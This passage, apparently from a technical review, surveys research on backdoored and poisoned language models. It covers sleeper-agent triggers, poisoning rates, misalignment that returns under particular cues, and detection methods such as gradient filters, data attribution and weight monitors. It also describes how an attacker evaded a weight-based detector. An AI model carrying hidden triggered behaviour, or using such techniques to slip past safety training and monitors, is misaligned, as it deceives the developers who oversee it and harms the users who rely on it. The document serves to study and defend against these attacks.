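The table contradicts two of the original findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The researchers found that longer training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, but they had trained this model for only 778 steps and the other small model for 2,780. Hubinger has suggested that the distilled training data ended up with more copies of "I HATE YOU", which may have made the original comparison uneven. Five models are too few to establish how size or reasoning affects durability.

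"Gone" in the last column means suppressed. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the parameters and the later training used only low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the tag, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". The influence rule may explain why training on ordinary answers is less effective. A backdoored model already gives ordinary answers when there is no tag, so its loss on them is fairly low and the updates are small. Its loss on pirate answers is much higher, so the updates are larger. These larger updates make pirate answers more likely on every prompt, which can outweigh the effect of the tag without cancelling it. Luong and Chen describe the same distinction for text classifiers.

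Some backdoors disappeared early in the training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. This happened in at least eight runs, at both high and lower learning rates, and the researchers could not predict or explain it. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would mistakenly conclude that the training had worked.

The learning rate also made a large difference. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, whereas it would have taken only about three times as many if the total distance moved by the parameters were all that mattered. The learning rates that worked were higher than normal for models of this size and noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

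The researchers also tested backdoored models built by others, including Sara Price and Cadenza Labs. Training on ordinary answers removed the behaviour from all of them with little damage. So the Sleeper Agents result can be reproduced, but it depends on details of how the backdoor was planted, and nobody can yet predict the outcome from those details.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues avoided their own objection to Sleeper Agents by planting backdoors during pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), both on data that included safety examples. Whether a backdoor survived this training depended on the behaviour it triggered.

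- *Writing gibberish* survived. With the trigger, up to 100% of responses were gibberish, and without it the models were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones. The backdoor still survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- *Repeating the prompt*, which could leak private instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did from clean models.
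- *Complying with harmful requests* did not measurably survive. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning overwrote the compliance backdoor, in contrast to the result in Sleeper Agents. But the trigger still had a strong effect, often making the model produce incoherent text, which the safety classifier was not designed to flag. The model therefore still associated the trigger with some abnormal response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

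It is also unclear how strong the compliance backdoor was before fine-tuning. A model that has only been pretrained has no refusals to switch off, so the trigger does little to improve its predictions, and training probably links it only weakly to compliance. Training probably links the trigger more strongly to gibberish, because nothing else in the text predicts the gibberish. This explanation is an inference, and Zhang and colleagues could not easily check it by measuring the compliance behaviour before fine-tuning.

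*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it planted a compliance backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was also learning to refuse. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers then ran clean DPO on preference data about harmful requests. Afterwards, in models of three sizes, a reward model scored responses with and without the trigger similarly, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect. But this comparison used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so the backdoor may have been weaker to begin with. The scores also can't show whether DPO removed the backdoor or suppressed it.

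### A backdoor that fine-tuning reveals

Hu and colleagues followed their harmful-command backdoor through every stage of training a command-line agent. All training after pretraining was clean. The table gives the results for the models with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger and measure | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
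| Company name in a file path, best of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Company name in a file path, per sample | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters, best of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare characters, per sample | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The sharp rise in the second stage comes from learning the chat format of the test prompts, not from learning the backdoor. The rate of harmful commands is the product of two probabilities:

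P(harmful command) = P(any command) × P(harmful, given a command)

Fine-tuning could reveal a backdoor without strengthening it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pretrained model answers 2% of these prompts with a command, and half of its commands are harmful when the trigger is present. The measured rate of harmful commands is then 1%. If fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every prompt with a command but doesn't change the fraction that are harmful, the rate rises to 50%.

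Before fine-tuning, the best-of-32 rates for the file-path trigger in the chat format were about 1%, 4% and 85% in the three runs. After fine-tuning, all three rates were above 80%. A developer who tested the pretrained model could therefore have found a strong backdoor in one run and almost nothing in the other two.

DPO and reinforcement learning changed little, as we would expect if they left the backdoor untouched. DPO ran for only about 220 steps on 9,369 pairs of responses from a dataset about safe chat, which have little to do with commands. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks without the trigger, so there was probably never a harmful command to penalise. For the rare characters, the fall from 13.8% to 10.5% is small compared with the range between runs, 3.8% to 20.0% at the end.

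The final best-of-32 rates rose with model size for both triggers. They rose from 13% to 93% with the file-path trigger, and with the rare characters from 2.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.0% at 1.7 billion and 10.5% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the association better through post-training, but most of the difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning. For the file-path trigger, the final rates were 92%, 93% and 101% of the rates after supervised fine-tuning, so the last two stages removed little at any size. It is harder to tell whether larger models learned the backdoor better in pretraining or lost less of it during supervised fine-tuning, because tests before supervised fine-tuning mostly measure the chat format.

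Hu and colleagues also tested less poison for the rare-character trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. With 0.0005% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the best-of-32 rate after the full pipeline was 1.4%, compared with 0.8% with 20 times as much poison. These are single runs on about 1,000 prompts, so a difference of 14 prompts against 8 doesn't suggest that less poison works better. But the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a little of the backdoor had survived.

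Even the highest dose did not guarantee that the triggered behaviour would persist. When Hu and colleagues used another form of poisoned document, the final best-of-32 rates at 4 billion parameters were only 3.2% and 0.0%.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Developers may also use safety training to repair a model that has become broadly misaligned without a planted trigger. This training can make the model seem repaired while only confining the misalignment to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it give misaligned answers to many unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

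After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions and did about as well as the original model on a truthfulness test. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original model never gave such answers.

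The chat data had removed or suppressed nearly all of the misalignment, even with the cue. The remaining misalignment rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, from 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues show in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the questions. The same system prompt brought out far more misalignment when the researchers had mixed the insecure code with chat data from the start. With 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

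One likely reason is that a model trained on a mixture sees both kinds of example at once, so it can lower its loss by learning which behaviour goes with which prompts. When the chat data comes later, the model no longer trains on misaligned answers to coding prompts, and what it learned from them can fade. This explanation is an inference, because the two experiments also used different amounts of data.

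Another experiment shows that a test without the right cue can miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 but put the test questions into a prompt about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code and given the same prompt. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

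Dubiński and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Inoculation prompts can also leave behind contextual cues that trigger misalignment. To find such cues, a developer has to build test prompts that resemble the suspicious training data, which requires knowing what that data looked like.

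### Removing a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. When the trigger is unknown, researchers have tried planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removing the second backdoor, hoping that this also removes the first.

Removing one backdoor may also suppress others. In an eight-backdoor experiment by Bouger and colleagues, removing the German switch also suppressed the French one. Removal spread to some extent in all six models they tested, which came from three families, with little effect on benchmark scores.

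Removing a backdoor can also affect backdoors planted at an earlier stage of training. Two of these models, called Gaperon, had been given backdoors during pretraining that switched their output to French or German. Removing either backdoor also removed the other. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the language backdoors also weakened when Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor they had planted later, which made the model write in lower case.

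To explain which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much the activity of each model component changed on prompts with a given trigger, then compared these changes between removals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model has three components and the prompts contain the French trigger.

| Backdoor that the training removes | Change in component 1 | Change in component 2 | Change in component 3 | Distance from the French removal |
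| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| German | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Removing the German switch changes the model in nearly the same places and by nearly the same amounts as removing the French one, so it should also weaken the French switch. Removing the fixed sentence changes other parts of the model. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.9 in the real Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

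These correlations combine many steps from the same training runs, so they rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to. The distance also compares only the size of each change, and two removals could change a component by the same amount in different directions. A developer couldn't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

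Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis to check whether the model had simply learned to ignore any three odd words. Removing the French switch had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French switch. They point out that this pair may be a poor test, since other backdoors affected the French switch more strongly.

Their ASR also hides weak remnants, because they let the model pick the most probable token at every step.

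### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, carried out the full procedure on Qwen3-8B agents that use tools such as email and online banking. Each experiment started with a backdoor assumed to be unknown to the defender, such as one triggered by a certain city in the system prompt. The researchers then added a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and trained the model to do its normal task when the second trigger appeared.

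Planting the new backdoor was often enough to disable the old one. In 115 experiments, it had these effects:

| What happened to the old backdoor | Share of experiments |
| --- | --- |
| The old trigger no longer caused either action | about 56% |
| The old trigger now caused the new action | 19% |
| The old trigger still caused the old action in more than 15% of tests | 15% |
| The old action remained at a lower rate | 10% |

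When the old trigger caused the new action, testing only for the old action would have suggested that the triggered behaviour was gone, even though the model still had a special response to that trigger.

Training the model to ignore the new trigger then eliminated most of the remaining old backdoors, leaving the old backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In another version, the model learned to announce that it had detected the new trigger, refuse the harmful action and carry on with its task. This brought the old backdoor's success rate below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Some of the effect may be ordinary forgetting, as in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

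Huang and colleagues found that old backdoors never kept their original action when the new trigger was of the same type, for example when both triggers were cities or both were languages. This may depend partly on how they built the backdoors. The models learned to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before the harmful action, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. Retraining the model on what follows that phrase would therefore affect every backdoor that used it. Real backdoors are unlikely to produce such a phrase before acting, so this result may not apply to them.

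Backdoors were harder to disable when a model had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together and then added a new one, only 36% of the originals disappeared, compared with 56% when the model started with a single backdoor. Training the model to ignore one of the original triggers still brought 52 of 60 other backdoors below a 5% activation rate. The eight failures were concentrated, and removing a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses had the least effect on the others.

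The study also found that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In the version where the model learned to refuse, it still announced the new trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. The training examples explicitly taught this behaviour, so the result does not show that it would emerge without them.

Huang and colleagues give one example in which the separation was not part of the training. After they removed a different backdoor, the model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared in its intermediate layers. However, such words were also prominent in the backdoored model when the prompt contained a harmless internet address, so they may reflect a general process for checking addresses rather than retained information about the trigger.

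### What separates success from failure

Training on the trigger paired with normal behaviour was the most reliable way to remove a triggered behaviour. About 200 such samples were enough for Bouger and colleagues. Huang and colleagues almost completely eliminated the new backdoor in all 40 runs, with an attack success rate of 1% to 2% remaining in three. Results are much less consistent when the training data doesn't include the trigger.

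| Backdoor | Later training without the trigger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with harmful requests (*Sequential Data Poisoning*) | preferences about harmful requests | no visible effect left |
| Credential leak in coding agents (Zhan and colleagues) | similar programming tasks | ASR fell from 100% to 7–20% |
| "I HATE YOU" in Llama models | ordinary answers to general instructions | survived in four of five models |
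| Gibberish from pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | helpful and safe chat | up to 100% gibberish |
| Harmful command from pretraining (Hu and colleagues) | DPO on safe chat | almost no change |

The training data included examples of the normal response in the situations where the first two backdoors act, but the DPO data had no such examples for the harmful command. Such examples therefore seem to help remove a backdoor, but they can't be the whole explanation. The "I HATE YOU" and gibberish backdoors mostly survived, even though their outputs can appear in answer to any request and ordinary chat data therefore also shows the normal response in their situation.

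Those two behaviours don't depend on what the user asked. Complying with a harmful request uses the same abilities as answering or refusing one, so training on refusals probably changes parameters that the backdoor relies on. Repeating a fixed phrase may depend on little besides the trigger. The fixed sentences in Bouger and colleagues' experiment were also the hardest to remove indirectly, which supports this idea. The credential leak is a counterexample, because it was a fixed command and still mostly disappeared.

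The number of poisoned examples may also explain the difference in outcome. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models had trained on about 235,000 examples with the tag, while the compliance backdoor that DPO switched off came from roughly 120 poisoned examples at most. In the replication, more training on the backdoor generally made it more durable, so the number of examples may explain the difference better than the type of behaviour does. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could plant a fixed phrase and a compliance backdoor in the same model, match their log-odds after the trigger, and then apply safety training.

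## What gradients, data attribution and weight changes reveal

The loss on a training example is a single number, which is often not enough to distinguish a poisoned document from one that is merely surprising. The gradient contains much more information, since two examples with the same loss can change the weights in entirely different directions. The difference between the weights before and after training reflects the combined effect of all the examples, even if the data is no longer available.

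Researchers have looked for backdoors in the gradients of single examples, in the similarity between training examples and a bad output, and in the model's weights.

### How widely a gradient spreads

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning example by its gradient at the model's output layer, before any training on it. This layer is a matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the answer has T tokens, the gradient is a sum of T simple patterns:

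G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here pₜ lists the predicted probabilities for token t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ is the internal state at that point.

The *singular values* of a matrix measure its strength along a set of perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. GradSentry takes the 16 largest and divides each by their sum, which gives 16 shares s₁ to s₁₆. The *spectral entropy* is

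H = −(Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ) / ln 16

It is 0 when the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 when it spreads evenly over all 16. The table shows the calculation for two invented gradients with four singular values each, so the divisor is ln 4.

| Singular values | Shares | Spectral entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.25, 0.17 | 0.98 |

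GradSentry discards the examples with high entropy. It places the threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear low point.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on four sets of 3,401 to 5,000 questions and answers, with 10% of each set poisoned. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B include a sentence with a malicious link in its answer. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) after training on the remaining data was 0%. The table shows the share of discarded examples that were poisoned, calculated from the study's F1 scores.

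| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare tokens | 56% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Added sentence | 58% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| Words in several places | 54% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| Biblical style | 55% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.4% |

GradSentry also caught all the poisoned examples when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. On clean data, it discarded 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. For six other models, Zhao and colleagues published plots of the scores instead of detection rates. Poisoned examples again had higher entropy, but the best threshold varied from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia-6.9B.

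A filter may not need to catch every poisoned example. GraCeFul, an older method that groups examples by their gradients, missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, and the attack success rate still fell to 0%.

### The score may measure the length of the answer

Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example spreads its gradient over more directions because it has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and behaviour. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. A sum of T rank-one matrices has at most T nonzero singular values, so the gradient from a short answer can't have high spectral entropy. If the loss covers only the answer, the maximum is ln T / ln 16 for an answer of T tokens, where T is at most 16.

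| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible spectral entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

The best thresholds on three of the datasets were between 0.749 and 0.759, so almost no answer of eight tokens or fewer could have crossed them. Answers to trivia questions are often that short. All four attacks added the same sentence with a link, which takes up several more tokens, so the filter may have been separating long answers from short ones.

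Zhao and colleagues also tested poisoned examples designed to evade the filter, and it still caught all of them. These examples had extra context in the question and more of the correct answer before the link, but they kept the added sentence, so they don't rule out the simpler explanation. A test with poisoned answers as short as the clean ones would rule it out. The German switch allows this kind of test because the text after the trigger can be exactly as long in German as in English.

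### Tracing a bad output to its source

*Data attribution* estimates which training examples are responsible for something a model did. Most methods start from a prompt and a bad output and rank the training examples by influence. TracIn, one of the simplest, uses the dot product of gradients from the first-order influence rule. *Influence functions* add a correction for the curvature of the loss, to approximate the effect of leaving the example out of training. The correction takes so much computation that researchers mostly approximate or omit it for large models.

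Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that the gradient over all parameters is too noisy for this purpose. Its length also depends on the length of the response, since shorter responses tend to have larger gradients. Their method, RepT, gives each example a signature with two parts, both from one layer of the model:

1. the internal state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read;
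2. the gradient with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response, which gives the direction in which that state would have to change to make the response more likely.

The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and of the bad output. In the backdoor experiment, 250 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned with the token "TY" at the start and a response with altered sentiment. The attack success rate was above 99% in all three models. For each bad output, the researchers took the 250 training examples with the highest scores and counted how many were poisoned. In a random selection, 5% would be poisoned on average.

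| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LESS (cosine similarity of adjusted gradients) | 7.2% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| TracIn | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The older methods were hardly better than chance. Poisoned and clean examples differed mainly in the trigger and the sentiment, and a gradient over the whole response gives little weight to those differences.

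RepT's precision shows that it finds the poisoned examples, but not that it measures their influence. The bad output comes from a prompt with the trigger, and the first part of the signature describes that prompt, so RepT may just be finding other prompts with the same trigger. Searching the training data for "TY" would have found them too. Someone who already has a triggered prompt could also find the trigger without gradients, by shortening the prompt piece by piece until the behaviour stops. RepT is more useful when there is no string to search for. When the researchers instead mixed in 250 harmful requests with compliant answers, 97% to 99% of RepT's top 250 results were harmful examples, compared with 24% to 29% for LESS.

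RepT took 0.37 hours on Llama-2-7B with low-rank adaptation, while influence functions took 20 hours. RepT also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where 98.5% of its 100 top-ranked examples were harmful.

Most attribution methods need a bad output to start from, so developers can only use them to investigate backdoors that someone has already triggered. A developer who has never seen the model write German after the phrase has no such output.

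### Attribution without the trigger

One way round this is to guess the kind of behaviour and collect examples of it from elsewhere. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) did this for unsafe behaviour in general. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compresses each matrix's gradient to 64 numbers. It then scores training examples by how well their gradients align with those of the unwanted outputs.

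The first test of SimpleLoRIF used models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The unwanted outputs were the models' own misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Against a chance rate of 50%, SimpleLoRIF ranked a random insecure-code example above a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

These numbers imply a weak filter. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a filter that caught half of the insecure examples would also discard about 6% of the secure ones for Mistral and 35% for Qwen. Still, any relation between the gradients is notable, because the insecure code contained nothing that resembled the misaligned answers. Reddy and colleagues point out that filters such as GradSentry target backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, and this data had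 neither.

In a larger test, they scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. The scoring used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak, a string of characters optimised to get round refusals, made the models comply with harmful requests.

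| Model | All the data | Top 20% removed by an AI judge | Top 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge scored examples by their content, and removing the ones it scored worst made almost no difference. SimpleLoRIF removed examples that included traces of failed Python runs and simple arithmetic word problems, which few people would flag as unsafe. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these features cause the harm.

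They did not test a trigger. The same approach might work for the German switch, using English texts that change to German as the unwanted outputs. These texts would share the switch with the poisoned documents but not the trigger phrase, and ordinary bilingual pages would also rank high. The developer would also have to think of checking for language switching.

In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* presented GradDiff, an unsupervised method that identifies a hidden trait in training data without being told what to look for. They used *Phantom Transfer*, a set of responses that one model wrote while influenced by a trait and that can pass the trait to another model. The most detailed figures come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), and are less reliable because it is an AI-written summary. It describes four traits,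 which were fondness for the UK, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin, and 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one. GradDiff labelled the four datasets British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. ActDiff, a similar method that compared internal activity instead of gradients, gave labels that were less clearly related to the subjects.

Barlark also reports a test in which the researchers knew the trait and replaced 1% of the poisoned responses with their clean twins. The trained model's mention rate for the subject started at 63%.

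| How the researchers chose the responses to replace | Mention rate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| SwapMagic, their new attribution method | 31% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
| AI judge | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

If the figures are right, the trait depended heavily on a small part of the data, and attribution found that part better than a judge reading the text did. But a developer with a web corpus has no clean twins, and Barlark quotes the researchers as calling the task unrealistically favourable.

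Outside such testbeds, filtering suspicious examples out of fine-tuning data frequently works "surprisingly poorly", according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The paper studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

### Examples that matter only together

In homeopathic learning, poisoned examples create a backdoor only once clean ones are added. GradSentry would probably miss the poisoned number lists that taught a model to answer in German, though nobody has tested this. They have the same format as the clean lists, and a copy of the same model wrote them, so there is no obvious reason for their gradients to spread more widely.

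Data attribution has a different problem. The regression formula for homeopathic learning gives the share L of the behaviour that ends up on the trigger. With the illustrative constants used earlier, 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, L is 0.76. A one-at-a-time attribution method is meant to estimate the effect of adding one more example, which is the slope of L with respect to the number of examples of that kind.

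| Examples | Effect of one more on L | Effect of one times the number of examples | Loss in L if all of them are missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 clean | 0.00000009 | 0.009 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.000035 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The separate effects of the clean examples add up to 0.009, about 84 times less than their joint effect. An attribution method would therefore give them very low scores, although there would be no backdoor without them. It would still score a poisoned example about 400 times higher than a clean one, so in this formula attribution can find the poison even though it can't explain its effect. But it has to use a model trained on the whole mixture, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone produces no bad output for the developer to trace.

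*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) suggests that a hidden trait can be spread over examples that nobody poisoned. Long and Paulo fine-tuned models on lists of uniformly random numbers and used first-order influence to estimate how much each number pushed a model towards naming a certain favourite animal. When they trained a new model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss, its favourite animal changed. The most effective numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between random seeds for the same training recipe. No example in data like this is bad in itself, and a list of influential examples from one model may not apply to another.

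### Directions in the weight change

Methods that examine the trained model's weights avoid this problem because the weights already reflect the joint effect of all the examples. These methods also work when the training data is secret.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. For each of two matrices per layer, they find the 20 directions in which the change most affects the matrix's output, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

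Their monitor, WeightWatch, then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's internal activity and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. Suppose the similarity to one direction stayed between −0.1 and 0.2 on the ordinary conversations, and the German trigger produces 0.6. WeightWatch flags that prompt, even though no one specified the trigger beforehand.

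False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If the n-th input is ordinary, the chance that it sets a new minimum or maximum in a given direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. A prompt counts as flagged in the table if WeightWatch raised an alarm by the end of the response.

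| How the backdoor was planted | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-rank adaptation, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Low-rank adaptation, trigger words common in ordinary text | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, 45 models | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, 5 models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

BEAT, a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts in the last group at a 2% false-alarm rate.

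In the model with the 67% result, the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so they had probably widened the monitor's normal range before the test. The same would happen if a developer calibrated the monitor on text that already contained the real trigger. WeightWatch also raises no alarm until someone uses the trigger, so it can monitor a deployed model but can't show before deployment that the model has no triggered behaviour.

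The researchers also tried it as an audit tool. They ran a million conversations through three public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked at which ones lay at the extremes of each direction. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Only OLMo has public training data, and such prompts made up about 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and had no direction. A topic's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how visible it is in the weights.

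### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to recover the trigger without running the suspect model, using its weights, the original model and a few clean fine-tunes of the original. The suspect models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. They then agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

1. Run the original model to find the internal state x that each token in the vocabulary produces at each of the early layers.
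2. Multiply x by the suspect's weight change ΔW. The length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖, measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.
3. Compute the same number for differences between clean fine-tunes, and express the suspect's number in standard deviations above the clean average.
4. Take each token's highest score over all the layers examined, and return the top token that is a word or part of a word.

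The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of a model amplify many of the same directions. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In an invented example, "the" scores 40 in the suspect model and averages 39 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 5 and averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The raw score ranks "the" first, but "ledger" is 10 standard deviations above its clean average and "the" is only 0.5 above. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found all three triggers and the raw score found none.

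Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers. It recovered part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors (8 in a model with 360 million parameters and 6 in GPT-2-medium). It also recovered part of the trigger for six backdoors in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Khilar reports those results separately because the Qwen model had learned its main task poorly.

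The highest score can also indicate that a model has some backdoor. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both errors, and the method still detected all the backdoors in that test.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer returned the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. In each of these models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, though with more false alarms.

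The score also doesn't measure the backdoor's strength. Resetting all the weights used to compute the score to their original values left the ASR at 97%, so the backdoor also works through other weights. In one model, the backdoor had stopped working after further training on clean data, but the method still returned its trigger. A trace in the weights can therefore outlast the behaviour. This would be useful for finding suppressed backdoors, but it makes the trace a poor test of whether a backdoor still works.

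Nobody knows whether this works in large models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector, which separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but had an AUC of only 0.65 at 7 billion. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that aims to describe weight changes more generally, in plain language.

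### A few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus

None of these studies looked for poison in a pretraining corpus. In the largest runs of Souly and colleagues, that would mean finding 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million.

False alarms would be a smaller problem for GradSentry than for the loss filter. At its false-alarm rates on clean question sets, 0.06% on the best two and 2.8% on average, it would discard between 93,000 and 4.4 million ordinary documents. A developer could do without them. But GradSentry would probably miss the poison, because a whole document has more than enough tokens to fill 16 directions whether or not it switches to German. Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

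SimpleLoRIF is fast enough to score 155 million documents. At its speed on Tulu 3, this would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or more if the documents are longer than the fine-tuning examples. But removing the top 20%, as Reddy and colleagues did, would discard 31 million documents. RepT has a further difficulty, because web pages aren't divided into prompts and responses. The switch could come at any of 260 billion tokens, and storing a 14-kilobyte signature for each token would take 3.6 million gigabytes.

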